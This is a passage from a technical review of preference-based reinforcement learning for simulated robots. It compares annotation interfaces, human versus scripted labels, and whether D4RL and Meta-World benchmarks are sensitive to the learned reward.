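An interface can also let people compare groups of clips instead of individual pairs. *Interactive Groupwise Comparison for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kompatscher, Shi and colleagues, 2025) presents a tool that arranges all the recorded clips in a circular chart, with similar behaviour close together. The user selects two groups of clips, removes any that don't fit, and decides which group is closer to the desired behaviour. The tool converts this choice into pairwise labels. With groups of six and four clips, it records six pairs, enough to include every clip at least once. The researchers had also tried recording all 24 possible pairs, but the resulting policies often got stuck in poor behaviour.

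Ten people who used reinforcement learning in their work tried this tool and an ordinary pairwise one, half an hour after first seeing them. They gave feedback for 21 minutes with each, in seven three-minute rounds, and the researchers varied which tool came first. In the task, Hopper, participants were to prefer the robot that moved farther right, using height only as a tiebreaker.

| | Pairwise tool | Group tool |
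|---|---|---|
| Labels that contradicted the hand-designed reward | 12.8% | 10.8% |
| Average return of the trained agents | 648 | 1,043 |
| Participants whose agent did better with this tool | 3 | 7 |

Kompatscher and colleagues don't claim that the difference in returns is statistically significant. If the tools were equally good, the group tool would still have about a one in six chance of winning at least seven of ten sessions. Its average also depends heavily on one agent that scored over 2,500. Without that agent, the average would be about 880 or less, still above 648 but by a much smaller margin.

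The group tool produced 86.7% more labels in the same time, but one decision about two groups can produce six labels, so people didn't necessarily make 86.7% more decisions. In an ordinary label set, a person has watched two particular clips and chosen one, whereas a label from the group tool may only mean that one clip was in the better group. A mistake about a group also affects several labels at once. Two label sets of the same size may therefore contain different amounts of human judgement.

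The researchers also ran simulations to test whether the advantage came from having more labels or from choosing better comparisons. With equal numbers of labels, groups that the system suggested did worse than pairs. Groups that a simulated user selected did somewhat better than pairs, though not significantly. But this simulated user could see the true average return of each group when choosing what to compare, which no real user can do.

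Participants found the group tool more useful but harder to use. One participant, whose agent scored highest, described the pairwise tool as quicker and less mentally demanding. The participants were experts who had half an hour of training, so it is uncertain whether crowd workers would do as well.

### Ties and numbers on the screen

Pairwise interfaces differ in smaller ways, which papers often mention only in an appendix. For example, the interface in *Residual Reward Models* (Cao, Rogel-García and colleagues, 2025) showed annotators more than the clips. The paper tested a method that starts from a rough hand-written reward and learns corrections to it from people's comparisons.

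| Study | Ties | Shown besides the clips |
|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | "Equal" counts half for each clip | Task description |
| Taranovic and colleagues | Not allowed | Progress through the 50 pairs |
| Cao and colleagues | Possible but discouraged | Each clip's total hand-designed reward |

In the study by Taranovic and colleagues, ten people each compared 50 pairs of videos of a robot arm pressing a button and 50 pairs of it opening a door, and they had to choose a winner every time. If the two videos looked equally good to someone in ten of the 50 pairs, ten of that person's labels are guesses, and the data don't show which ones. Guesses may also follow a pattern, for instance if the person always picks the video on the left when unsure. An "equal" button would have let readers count these pairs, but it also gives careless annotators an easy way to avoid a decision.

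Cao and colleagues had five volunteers compare clips of a simulated robot arm opening a window, with a training budget of 400 queries. The volunteers pressed the left or right arrow key to choose a clip, or the space bar to record a tie. Each clip's total reward appeared above the video, which the researchers intended as a reference for unclear pairs.

This display is almost the same as the one that shifted people's answers in the delivery game, where nobody had even suggested using the number. It could easily influence the volunteers too, especially as they were supposed to avoid ties. When volunteers relied on the number to choose, the label reflects the hand-designed reward rather than their own judgment. Kompatscher and colleagues instead kept the reward model's predictions off the screen to avoid influencing users.

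Cao and colleagues argue that their volunteers did not simply follow the number. They illustrate a kind of comparison in which most volunteers preferred the clip with the lower total because the higher-scoring movement looked clumsy or indirect. However, they don't report how many such pairs there were or how many people chose the lower total ("most" of five volunteers could mean three), so the example doesn't show how often people overruled the number. The researchers could have measured the number's influence by hiding it on a random half of the queries.

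### Do annotators have a preference before someone asks?

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues interpret their results by assuming that each person has a stable view of what is good, so the interface affects only how the person turns this view into an answer. But some annotators may have no view until they see the question.

Ghafouri and colleagues argue that people make up preferences on the spot when asked for value judgements, and the same might be true when they judge robot clips. An annotator with two buttons may take cues from anything on the screen, so a different interface might have produced the opposite answer. Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues cite work that treats preference labels as survey measurements, and findings that people sometimes override their own judgement when they know their answers will train an AI system.

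One could reply that the wording of the question matters less when annotators judge whether a robot has succeeded than when they judge which of two chatbot replies is more respectful. Annotators can see in a video whether a window is open, whatever their prior opinions. If two of them disagree, they can watch the video again to find out who is right.

The reply is convincing for clips that show a complete attempt, but many clips stop before the outcome. If the window isn't open yet in either clip, the annotator has to decide whether a fast, jerky approach is better than a slow, careful one, and may never have considered this. Even a precisely defined goal doesn't remove the problem. In the delivery game, every participant knew the exact value of a coin and of a completed delivery, yet the screen and the question still affected their answers. The question and the interface therefore probably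 affect robot labels less than value judgements, but how much less depends on where the clips end and on whether style matters.

### What a reusable label set needs to include

Other researchers can't judge what a set of answers measures unless they know how the annotators came to give them. At a minimum, a published label set should include:

- the exact question, the instructions and any training the annotators received;
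- the permitted answers, the weight assigned to each, and the number of answers discarded;
- a picture of the screen, including any rewards, suggestions or earlier answers it displayed;
- the recording each clip came from, its first and last steps, and whether the episode ended there;
- the person's original decision, if software derived several labels from it;
- a code for the annotator, the time of the answer, and which clip was on the left.

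With the exact steps in each clip, other researchers can calculate its partial return and estimate its regret under the hand-designed reward. They can then check which of the two better fits the answers before choosing a training method. Without this check, a method that assumes regret may do badly on labels from people who were asked about immediate outcomes, and readers may blame the method.

Before publishing, a team can also test how much its wording affects the answers. For example, it could show 200 of the original pairs to two new groups of annotators, one with the original wording and one with different wording. At ten seconds per answer, this takes just over an hour of labelling. If the original wording reproduces 85% of the original answers and the new wording only 70%, the wording accounts for a good part of the disagreement, and the team should not merge its labels with another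 team's as though both had asked the same question.

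## Do human labels differ from simulated ones enough to change results?

A scripted teacher may disagree with people on many queries and still produce agents that score about as well as those trained on human labels. Even when the scores differ considerably, it may still put competing methods in the right order. B-Pref and similar benchmarks exist to rank methods, so differences between scripted and human labels undermine them only when they change the ranking.

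*Preference Transformer* (Kim, Park and colleagues, 2023) measured how often human and simulated labels differ, how the scores differ, and which method wins. This is a different team from the one that grouped simulated users by taste. They used 12 datasets: four from AntMaze, four of the robots Hopper and Walker2d, and four from Robosuite, a simulator in which a robot arm lifts a cube or moves a can into a bin.

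### How often people and scripted teachers disagree

The researchers labeled the clips themselves because they worried that crowd feedback would be noisy and thought that control tasks need judges who know robotics. They compared 100 to 1,000 pairs of three-second clips per dataset, 4,600 in all, and could answer "equal". They report that most datasets took ten minutes at most, including some with 500 pairs. For those, that leaves at most 1.2 seconds per pair, less than the length of one clip. Either the reported times are wrong or the annotators often answered before the clips ended.

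The scripted teacher was the error-free kind. Kim and colleagues describe its disagreement with the human labels as quite high on every task. In one AntMaze pair, the scripted label favors the robot nearer the goal, although that robot has flipped over, and the person prefers the other one. In a Walker2d pair, the scripted label does not account for a fall.

The sum of rewards in a clip can easily fail to reflect a fall. A robot that lunges forward and is tipping over as the clip ends may collect more reward within the clip than one that walks steadily. A scripted teacher that compared regret instead of partial return would probably prefer the steady walker, as a person would, so a better rule would remove some of the disagreement between scripted and human labels.

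The instructions also account for some of the disagreement. Kim and colleagues told annotators to rank an unsteady Hopper lower even if it travelled farther, and a fallen ant lower even if it was closer to the goal. Annotators who contradicted the hand-designed reward on such clips were following these instructions, so that part of the disagreement is between the goal as written in English and the goal as written in code.

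Ties also inflate the figure, because people could call a tie but the scripted teacher had to choose a winner. AntMaze should have produced many ties, since its official reward is zero everywhere except at the goal. Yet the teacher in the example chose the nearer robot, so it seems to have used some measure of distance instead. The paper doesn't explain this.

Disagreement also varies a lot between studies. It was 11% to 13% in Kompatscher and colleagues' Hopper experiment but nearly 40% in Cheng and colleagues' backflip test, so it makes little sense to look for one realistic error rate to use for every simulated annotator.

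### What happens to the scores

Kim and colleagues trained three kinds of reward model on each source of labels, and then trained agents with IQL, eight runs per combination. A plain network scores each step on its own. An LSTM, a network with a running memory, scores each step in the light of the steps before it. Their own design, the Preference Transformer, also looks back, and in addition it learns how much each step should count. It replaces the plain sum of rewards in the Bradley-Terry formula with

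$$S = \sum_{t} w_t\, r_t$$

where r_t is the predicted reward at step t, and the weights w_t add up to 1 and depend on the whole clip. Take a clip of three steps with rewards of 1, 0.8 and −2, in which the ant flips at the end. Equal weights give S = −0.07, so the clip looks about neutral. Weights of 0.1, 0.1 and 0.8 give S = −1.42, and the flip decides the comparison, as it might for a person. In the trained model, the weights did rise sharply when the ant flipped or turned towards its goal.

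The table gives average normalised scores for AntMaze and locomotion, and success rates in per cent for the robot arm.

| Domain | Labels | Plain network | LSTM | Transformer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AntMaze | Scripted | 26.3 | 39.0 | 50.0 |
| AntMaze | Human | 20.2 | 24.3 | 49.4 |
| Locomotion | Scripted | 79.6 | 85.6 | 80.1 |
| Locomotion | Human | 62.4 | 71.0 | 83.7 |
| Robot arm | Scripted | 77.3 | 73.4 | 77.6 |
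| Robot arm | Human | 72.8 | 68.7 | 74.7 |

One of the scripted AntMaze results looks like a copying error. The LSTM and the transformer have the same score (66.13) and standard deviation (3.36) in one maze. The transformer's printed average implies a score of about 64.2 there, so the mistake is probably in the transformer's entry. It's too small to affect anything below.

Human labels lowered the scores of the plain network and the LSTM in every domain, by between 4 and 18 points. The transformer's averages changed by less than 4 points, but some of its individual scores changed much more, in opposite directions. Human labels raised its score from 23 to 42 in one large maze and lowered it from 45 to 20 in another. Both changes are more than three times their standard error. On the medium-replay file for Hopper, the plain network's score fell from 63 to 12.

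A lower score for agents trained on human labels doesn't necessarily mean the labels are worse. The same hand-designed reward produced the scripted labels and scores the agents, so the scoring favors scripted labels. This can't fully explain the gap, though, because the AntMaze score is the share of attempts in which the robot reaches the goal, and no annotator would prefer that it fail.

Later work makes it harder to say which source is better, even for a single dataset. Luu, Kim and colleagues (2026) present VOTP in *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning*. VOTP starts from ten labelled pairs, uses a network trained on videos of human activity to find similar clips among thousands of unlabelled pairs, and copies the preferences across. In simulation, they tested it with scripted labels on every dataset except Hopper's medium-replay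 file. For that file they used the human labels from Kim and colleagues, because they found that even large quantities of scripted labels didn't work for any of the methods they compared.

In the earlier study, the plain network did five times better on this file with scripted labels, so the two papers disagree about which source fails. Both trained agents with IQL, but the earlier team trained its reward models on whole 100-step clips, while the later team used 64-step pieces of them. The later paper's results are also not quite consistent, because a plain network that supposedly had scripted answers for the extra pairs still scored well on this file, at 91.3. Implementation probably matters as much here as who answered the queries.

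Repeating an experiment can also shift scores by this much. An, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference-based Policy Optimization without Reward Modeling*, ran the published Preference Transformer code on the same human labels for this Hopper file and got 59.7, where Kim and colleagues had reported 84.5. This gap is larger than most of the gaps between label sources in the table, but it is only about twice its standard error because the five new runs varied widely (the standard deviation was 25.8).

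An and colleagues also compared their own method, DPPO, with two versions of the Preference Transformer, one that trained its policy with IQL and the other with CQL. DPPO has no reward model. One network learns to predict which of two clips the annotator would prefer, and the policy then learns to act more like the agent in the preferred clip than the agent in the rejected one.

When scripted labels replaced human ones, the scores of DPPO and the IQL version stayed about the same, while those of the CQL version fell sharply. The two versions differ only in the algorithm that learns from the rewards, so a researcher who tested only IQL would have missed the large effect of label source found with CQL. An and colleagues conclude that the two kinds of labels aren't interchangeable, which seems right for scores.

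### Does the order of methods change?

In the study by Kim and colleagues, scripted and human labels rank the methods in the same order on AntMaze and on the robot arm. On locomotion, the LSTM comes first with scripted labels but the transformer comes first with human ones, so a benchmark that used only scripted labels would have ranked the wrong method first.

That reversal depends on one dataset, Hopper's medium-expert file:

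| Labels | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scripted | LSTM, 86 | Plain network, 80 | Transformer, 39 |
| Human | Transformer, 69 | Plain network, 58 | LSTM, 39 |

Without this dataset, the transformer beats the LSTM with both kinds of label, by 94 to 85 with scripted labels and by 89 to 82 with human ones. Scores on this dataset vary widely between runs, with standard deviations between 24 and 38. The LSTM's lead with scripted labels is 2.8 times its standard error, and the transformer's lead with human labels is 1.7 times. Those leads would be fairly good evidence of a real reversal if the dataset had been chosen in advance. But it is the most extreme of twelve, and it has only 100 labelled queries from each source. The eight runs repeat the training but not the labelling, so they can't show whether a second batch of labels would also have reversed the order.

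The best method changes on four other datasets, but the two winners on each differ by at most about 7 points under either label source. Another set of runs could easily undo a difference that small.

Switching from scripted to human labels changes the size of a method's advantage more clearly than it changes the ranking of methods. On locomotion, the transformer beats the plain network by half a point with scripted labels and by 21 points with human labels. A sensible researcher who saw only the scripted result would keep the simpler model and miss the larger gain, even though the ranking was correct. Kim and colleagues warn that evaluation with scripted teachers can mislead, and I think this is their best evidence for it.

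The AntMaze ranking looks more solid, and the researchers' own judgments support it. When they watched pairs of trained agents without knowing which method had produced each, they preferred the transformer's. But they had also supplied the training labels, so this mostly shows that the transformer learned what they wanted.

However, An and colleagues left AntMaze out of their tests because of a bug. The recordings are based on a random goal in each episode, while the test environment always uses the same one. When they made the test goal random as well, the score of IQL with the hand-designed reward fell from 62.0 to 1.5 in one medium maze. The agreement between the two label sources therefore comes from a test with a fixed goal.

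The methods An and colleagues compared appear to rank in the same order with human and scripted labels. DPPO had the best average with scripted labels, and it also led with human labels on locomotion, pen twirling and a set of kitchen tasks. The CQL version of the Preference Transformer came last on all three with human labels. It did even worse with scripted labels, but its rank could hardly fall further. The label source therefore affects estimates of how weak that method is, but not the choice of which method to use.

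Mixing label sources within one benchmark can also determine which method ranks first. Luu and colleagues report an average of 92.8 for VOTP and 83.2 for LiRE, a rival that sorts clips into a ranked list, on the four locomotion datasets. On the three datasets with scripted labels, the individual scores average 95.8 for LiRE and 93.4 for VOTP. VOTP's whole lead comes from the fourth dataset, Hopper with human labels, where it scored 91.1 and LiRE scored 52.1. (LiRE's four scores average 84.9, not 83.2, so one of the printed numbers is wrong, but correcting it wouldn't put VOTP clearly ahead on the scripted datasets.)

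The average depends on the one dataset where the researchers had replaced scripted labels with human ones, so a reader who looks only at the average would mistake it for a result about scripted labels. This doesn't prove that human labels favour VOTP, because LiRE may do badly on that dataset whoever labels it.

### Crowds instead of experts

Most of these human labels came from researchers who knew the tasks and wrote or followed careful instructions. A crowd contains many people, so it may differ from a scripted teacher in other ways. Yuan and colleagues trained agents on both crowd and scripted labels. Zhou and Biyik (2026), in *Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences*, instead measured how well reward models predict a crowd's answers.

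Their method tracks a reward model's uncertainty and uses it to choose the next query. They compared it with four other ways of estimating uncertainty, mainly on labels from a scripted teacher that makes random errors. On crowd labels, none of the five methods predicted held-out answers well. They attribute this to the crowd having several ideas of good behaviour, when every method assumed a single annotator with only one.

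That may be right, but careless answers would also make a crowd hard to predict. The measure in question is the average log-likelihood, the logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the answer people actually chose. A perfect prediction scores 0 and a coin toss scores −0.69. Suppose everyone wants the same thing but answers wrongly 20% of the time. The best possible model then scores

$$0.8 \ln 0.8 + 0.2 \ln 0.2 \approx -0.50$$

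If nobody makes mistakes but 60% of the crowd prefers smooth walking and 40% prefers speed, the best single model scores −0.67 on pairs where these preferences conflict, little better than a coin toss. This crowd's labels look as noisy as the careless crowd's, but a researcher could tell the two apart by fitting a separate reward model to each annotator. The separate models would predict almost perfectly for the crowd with mixed tastes, but would do no better than the shared model for the careless crowd. This requires codes showing which annotator gave each label, which Uni-RLHF's labels lack.

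A poor prediction score does not necessarily mean a poor agent. In the experiments with scripted labels, reward models from all five methods led to policies that performed about equally well. Zhou and Biyik report prediction quality for the crowd labels, and ranking the methods by agent performance could give quite a different order.

If annotators do have mixed preferences, scripted benchmarks have a more basic problem than an unrealistic error rate. A scripted teacher has one goal, so a method that can represent several competing goals gains nothing from that ability, and it may well lose to a simpler method because it needs more data or computing time. Zhou and Biyik suggest one such method, a particle filter that could track several candidate reward functions at once, though they expect it to be less efficient. To show its value, a benchmark would need either a real crowd or a simulated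 one whose members disagree.

### Could a scripted teacher be fitted to people?

Defenders of simulation can reply that this evidence doesn't count against scripted teachers in general. The teacher in the comparisons by Kim and colleagues and An and colleagues made no errors, so it was easy to criticize. Researchers could adjust B-Pref's settings until the teacher answers like a person, and then run as many experiments as they like.

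The rationality constant β shows how this would work. Suppose that, when two Hopper clips differ by 30 points of reward, people choose the higher-scoring clip 80% of the time. The formula for the stochastic teacher gives

$$\beta = \frac{\ln(0.8/0.2)}{30} \approx 0.046$$

With β = 1, B-Pref's simulated teacher would choose the lower-scoring clip about once in ten trillion such queries. A few hundred human answers would be enough to estimate a realistic error rate. The same answers could also be used to estimate the threshold for ties and how much extra weight people give to the end of a clip.

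Fitting β corrects how often the teacher departs from the reward, but not in which comparisons. If the clip with 30 extra points shows a robot falling over, the fitted teacher still prefers it 80% of the time, while a person who has read the instructions almost never does. Researchers can fix this by changing what the teacher rewards, either by adding a penalty for falls or by having it compare clips by regret. They would then have to score the trained agents by the amended reward too, because otherwise the agents would lose points for doing what the teacher trained them to do.

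Kim and colleagues had human and scripted answers for the same tasks, so they could have tried fitting the scripted teacher to the human answers, but they left it unchanged and called for a new benchmark. An and colleagues didn't adjust theirs either. The closest work to a fitted teacher is the study that Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues build on, which tested whether partial return or regret better predicts people's choices. It didn't use the better formula to rank learning methods for robots.

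A convincing test would fit the teacher on some datasets and check whether it reproduces the human ranking on others. Hopper's medium-expert file is an obvious candidate, because the error-free teacher exactly reversed the human ranking there. The file would first need several new batches of human answers to confirm that the human ranking is stable.

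## Can the test tasks tell a good reward from a bad one?

Most comparisons of labels or methods rely on the trained agent's score, which is a useful measure only if the agent needs the labels to perform well. If a robot learns to walk well when every step earns the same reward, a high score after training on crowd labels is not evidence that the labels were good, and agents trained on careful and careless labels may score about the same.

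Researchers can check whether a test task separates good rewards from bad ones by using a constant-reward baseline. They train an agent on the same recordings with the same algorithm, but give it the same reward at every step, so the reward gives no information about its behaviour. If an agent trained on a reward learned from human labels scores higher, researchers can attribute only the difference to the labels.

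### Why a useless reward can produce a good agent

Most offline algorithms keep the agent close to the recorded behaviour. If a competent agent made the recordings, that is enough to look competent.

Advantage-weighted regression (AWR) shows this most clearly. It trains the policy to imitate the recorded actions, but gives each action a weight:

$$w = \exp\left(\frac{R - V}{\beta}\right)$$

R is the total reward that followed the action in the recording, V is the total the algorithm expects from that state, and β controls how much the weights vary. (This β is not the rationality constant of a scripted teacher.) If every reward is zero, R and V are zero, and every action gets a weight of e⁰, or 1. The algorithm then imitates everything in the file.

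A constant reward other than zero can do better than imitation when some episodes end early. Suppose two Hopper recordings pass through the same state. In one the robot hops for another 200 steps, and in the other it falls after 100. With a reward of 1 per step, R is 200 and 100, and V is about 150. If β is 50, the weights are 2.7 and 0.37, so the agent imitates the action that preceded the longer run about seven times as strongly. The reward is the same at every step, but longer episodes collect more of it, so the agent learns to favor actions that avoid a fall.

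### Measuring how much the reward matters

In *Benchmarks and Algorithms for Offline Preference-Based Reward Learning*, Shin, Dragan and Brown (2023) tested how much D4RL scores depend on the reward. They trained agents on each dataset with three different rewards: the hand-designed reward, a constant equal to its average over the dataset, and zero. They also measured a policy that acts at random. They tried four offline algorithms, and their table of 17 tasks reports AWR results averaged over three runs.

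They summarize each task with a degradation percentage:

$$\text{degradation} = 100\% \times \frac{\max(T - B,\ 0)}{T - W}$$

T is the return with the hand-designed reward, and B and W are the best and worst of the other three returns. A task gets 0% if a useless reward does as well on it as the hand-designed one.

In the medium-sized Maze2D task, a ball must roll to a target. The hand-designed reward gives a return of 134.6, the average reward 30.5, zero reward 34.5 and random actions 44.8. The degradation is (134.6 − 44.8) / (134.6 − 30.5), or 86%. In the recordings, the ball travels to randomly chosen places, so imitating them doesn't teach an agent to head for this target.

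On HalfCheetah's medium-replay file, the four returns are 4,138.2, 3,934.7, 3,830.2 and −285.8. The degradation is 4.6%, which is the gap between the two highest returns (203.5) divided by the gap between the highest and the lowest (4,424.0). An agent with no information about the goal can earn most of the highest return by copying the running already recorded in the file.

| Task | Degradation | Hand-designed reward | Random policy | Zero reward | Average reward |
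|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Maze2D, U-shaped | 87.3% | 104.4 | 49.5 | 55.0 | 56.5 |
| Maze2D, medium | 86.3% | 134.6 | 44.8 | 34.5 | 30.5 |
| Merging traffic, random data | 57.7% | 160.3 | 117.0 | 85.6 | 85.2 |
| HalfCheetah, random data | 20.0% | 11.0 | −285.8 | −48.3 | −49.4 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 4.6% | 4,138.2 | −285.8 | 3,830.2 | 3,934.7 |
| HalfCheetah, expert | 0% | 467.8 | −285.8 | 493.1 | 511.1 |
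| Hopper, random data | 0% | 123.3 | 18.3 | 29.1 | 129.8 |
| Hopper, medium | 0% | 1,152.1 | 18.3 | 963.6 | 1,192.8 |

Shin and colleagues set a threshold of 20% to leave room for a learned reward to improve on a useless one. They kept the first four tasks in the table and a kitchen task for a robot arm. The remaining HalfCheetah tasks and all five Hopper tasks did not meet the threshold.

Hopper's random file shows why zero reward alone is not a sufficient baseline. The average reward does slightly better there than the hand-designed one, so the degradation is 0%. If zero were the only useless reward in the test, the degradation would be 90% and the task would look ideal. The average reward beats zero on all five Hopper files, as one would expect if episode length gives the agent useful information.

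The percentage can mislead in both directions. HalfCheetah's random file only just reaches the threshold, yet all three agents trained on it barely move. The one trained with the hand-designed reward earns a return of 11, while an expert earns about 12,000. On the expert file, the hand-designed reward produces a normalised score of only about 6. The 0% there means that AWR failed with every reward, not that it succeeded with every reward.

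The same study shows how this affects comparisons of methods. Shin and colleagues tested five ways of choosing queries, with a scripted teacher giving the answers. On a scale where random actions score 0 and training on the hand-designed reward scores 100, the five methods scored between 94 and 103 on HalfCheetah's medium file. Training on the average reward from the earlier experiment would score 97, so a method could do well there without learning anything from the answers. In the medium maze, the methods scored between 44 and 86, and training on zero reward would score −11.

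### The survival instinct

Agents with useless rewards sometimes do much better than the behaviour in their recordings, which imitation can't explain. *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Misra and colleagues, 2023) attributes this to the caution built into offline algorithms. These algorithms assign a low value to anything the recordings don't cover, because there is no data on what would happen there. The agent therefore has an incentive to spend the whole episode in situations the recordings cover, whatever the reward. Li and colleagues call this a survival instinct.

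One example is a small grid with a key and some lava. The hand-designed reward is +1 for touching the key and −1 for touching lava. Recordings stop early when the agent touches lava, while an agent that reaches the key can stay there indefinitely. A cautious algorithm avoids whatever lies beyond the end of a short recording, so it favours paths that last, which lead to the key. The algorithm found the key with each of three wrong rewards, whereas plain imitation failed.

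The algorithm approximately maximizes the reward it receives among policies that stay within the data. The wrong reward does no harm if every policy that comes close to this maximum is also nearly optimal under the hand-designed reward. Li and colleagues call data with this property positively biased. Such data need not come from an expert, since recordings of poor behaviour can qualify if the longer ones are better.

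They tested five algorithms on 15 D4RL files and 15 robot-arm tasks, with three wrong rewards: zero, a random number between 0 and 1, and the hand-designed reward with its sign reversed. Each result is the average of ten runs. For Hopper and Walker2d, they also deleted the recorded falls before training with a wrong reward, because otherwise an agent could stay within the data by falling over. They trained with the hand-designed reward on the data without falls too, to separate the effect of deleting the falls from the effect of changing the reward. The table gives normalised scores for IQL and for ATAC, an algorithm with a mathematical guarantee of caution.

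| Hopper file and algorithm | Hand-designed reward | Same, falls deleted | Zero | Random numbers | Sign reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Medium, ATAC | 84.8 | 88.1 | 94.0 | 92.3 | 91.5 |
| Medium, IQL | 57.4 | 43.0 | 53.1 | 59.0 | 63.0 |
| Medium-replay, ATAC | 101.5 | 99.4 | 65.7 | 77.2 | 48.1 |
| Medium-replay, IQL | 61.0 | 6.1 | 16.5 | 1.5 | 3.5 |

The reversed reward penalizes Hopper for moving forward and for staying upright. On the medium file, ATAC still scored 91.5 with it and kept the robot up for 998 of 1,000 steps, compared with an average of 457 in the recordings. The medium-replay file contains more varied behaviour, so a policy can stay within the data in more ways without hopping well. On that file, wrong rewards lowered ATAC's score by 22 to 51 points.

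In the last row, the low scores with wrong rewards may have nothing to do with the rewards, because deleting the falls reduced IQL's score from 61.0 to 6.1 even with the correct reward. That row therefore doesn't strengthen the evidence that the reward matters. Throughout the table, Li and colleagues chose the algorithms' settings separately for each reward, by the normalised score of two trial runs. This gave the agents with wrong rewards some information from the hand-designed reward, though hardly enough to teach a robot to hop, since there were at most four settings to choose from.

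They propose to measure the bias of a dataset as

$$\text{bias} = \frac{J^*}{\max(J^* - J_{\min},\ 0)}$$

where J* is an estimate of the best possible return and J_min is the lowest return with any of the three wrong rewards. If the best possible score is 100, ATAC's results give 11.8 for Hopper's medium file and 1.9 for medium-replay. The higher the number, the less the reward matters.

This measure depends on the most harmful wrong reward and the degradation percentage on the least harmful, so the two can disagree. On HalfCheetah's medium-expert file, CQL scored 75.2 with the hand-designed reward, 81.2 with a zero reward and 42.4 with the reversed reward. The bias is only 1.7, which suggests that the reward matters a lot, but the degradation is 0%. The degradation percentage is the better guide for judging labels, because the worry is that they contain no information, and few annotators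 will systematically prefer the worse clip.

The same results show that a low score can be informative on a task where a high score isn't. On this file, a label set that scores 45 has done worse than no labels, although a score of 80 wouldn't show that the labels are good.

Li and colleagues see the survival instinct largely as good news, because an engineer with good recordings may get a safe, capable robot despite a flawed reward. The instinct is a problem only for someone who wants to use the robot's performance to find out whether the reward was flawed. They also warn that if the data is biased against what a user wants, even the correct reward may not produce the right behaviour.

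### The tasks with crowd labels

Yuan and colleagues use 24 D4RL tasks, of which nine are in locomotion, six in AntMaze and nine in Adroit. The two studies of useless rewards cover only the locomotion tasks, and Shin and colleagues leave out Walker2d. The CQL scores in the table come from Li and colleagues. For Hopper and Walker2d, both CQL columns give results for training without the recorded falls, so that only the reward differs between them.

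| Crowd-labelled file | Degradation with AWR | CQL, hand-designed reward | CQL, zero reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah, medium | 2.5% | 57.2 | 43.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-replay | 4.6% | 48.2 | 34.2 |
| HalfCheetah, medium-expert | 11.4% | 75.2 | 81.2 |
| Hopper, medium | 0% | 46.3 | 55.0 |
| Hopper, medium-replay | 0% | 4.4 | 1.9 |
| Hopper, medium-expert | 1.2% | 47.4 | 49.7 |
| Walker2d, medium | Not tested | 2.1 | 2.0 |
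| Walker2d, medium-replay | Not tested | 0.4 | 0.5 |
| Walker2d, medium-expert | Not tested | −0.2 | 0.8 |

None of the six files with an AWR result reaches the 20% threshold, but two of them would if the degradation formula used CQL's scores. With zero reward and a random policy as the alternatives, HalfCheetah's medium file would get 24% and its medium-replay file 29%.

A likely reason is that AWR made little use of the reward. With the hand-designed reward, it returned 4,096 on the medium file, a normalised score of 35, which is lower than CQL's score with no reward. Different recordings may also explain part of the gap, because D4RL has released several versions of its files. Li and colleagues used version 2, and the AWR table doesn't specify a version. In any case, a task's sensitivity to the reward depends on the algorithm, so a benchmark that ranks several algorithms needs a constant-reward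 baseline for each.

The CQL results for Walker2d and Hopper's medium-replay file can't show whether these tasks distinguish a good reward from a bad one, because without the recorded falls CQL fails even with the correct reward. The question therefore remains open for Walker2d, although this is the robot on which Yuan and colleagues got widely different scores from algorithms trained on the same set of crowd labels.

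The other domains have to be judged by the kind of data they contain. AntMaze resembles Maze2D in that most of its recordings lead somewhere other than the goal. An agent that just stays close to them should often miss the goal, so the reward probably matters, at least in the larger mazes. Adroit's expert files almost certainly fail the test, because AWR with zero reward is simple imitation. Simple imitation already outscores the expert on the hammering task, so a score above 100 there is not evidence of good labels.

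### Tests that depend more on the reward

The obvious remedy is to use tasks on which a good reward produces clearly better results than a bad one. Shin and colleagues did this with both human and scripted teachers. Six recruits each answered 100 randomly chosen queries about the medium maze, and the learning method then selected from this pool of answered queries. The best version of the method reached a return of 122.6, compared with 134.6 for the hand-designed reward and 34.5 for zero reward. This is much better evidence that human answers can teach an agent a goal than a similar result on Hopper would be.

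They also designed tasks whose goal differs from anything in the recordings. In one, a cart balances a pole on a short track, and the recordings are 1,000 episodes of random movement. An agent learned from preferences between clips to spin the pole anticlockwise for 190 of 200 steps, compared with 72 in the recordings. It couldn't have done this by staying close to average behaviour. However, most of the tasks in both groups are simple. Annotators need little judgement to compare clips of a ball in a maze, so methods that do well on such tasks may not do well when people have to judge a gait.

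In *Listwise Reward Estimation for Offline Preference-based Reinforcement Learning*, Choi, Jung and colleagues (2024) built a dataset of harder robot-arm tasks from the Meta-World simulator, because methods that had learned the wrong reward could still score well on D4RL. Most of the data comes from agents that were still learning, so it mixes good and bad attempts. They used it to test LiRE, which places each new clip in a ranked list through a series of comparisons. Every pair in the list then serves as a label, which gives about 11 labels per comparison answered. LiRE also changes the Bradley-Terry formula to use the predicted total reward instead of its exponential.

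The table shows success rates in per cent with IQL, averaged over six seeds. The two learned rewards each used 500 answers from a scripted teacher.

| Task | Hand-designed reward | Plain network, separate pairs | LiRE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press a button behind a wall | 56.3 | 0.1 | 79.1 |
| Close a box | 93.4 | 10.3 | 51.5 |
| Pull a lever | 98.5 | 50.5 | 95.7 |
| Open a drawer | 100.0 | 98.1 | 99.4 |

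The quality of the learned reward clearly matters on the first three tasks, but drawer opening doesn't distinguish between these two methods. In a small test, one of the researchers answered 200 queries for each method on another button task. The success rate was 38% with ordinary pairs and 78% with ranked lists, both using the usual exponential formula.

Even for the same Meta-World task, whether the reward matters can depend on how the data were recorded. Li and colleagues recorded tasks from this simulator using a competent program and noisy versions of it, and marked the end of an episode when the arm succeeded. An agent trained on this data with CQL to press a button succeeded in 88% of attempts with the hand-designed reward and 83% with a reward of zero. Li and colleagues note that without the marker, all episodes would have the same length, and the data would generally lack the bias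 that lets an agent succeed without a useful reward.

The main results of Choi and colleagues also lack a constant-reward baseline, which would need no annotators to run. The plain network's failure shows that a poor reward can ruin performance on these files, but a constant reward might do better than a misleading learned one, as it did with CQL on HalfCheetah. The new files also come without crowd labels, so researchers who want both human answers and a sensitive test have to collect the answers themselves.

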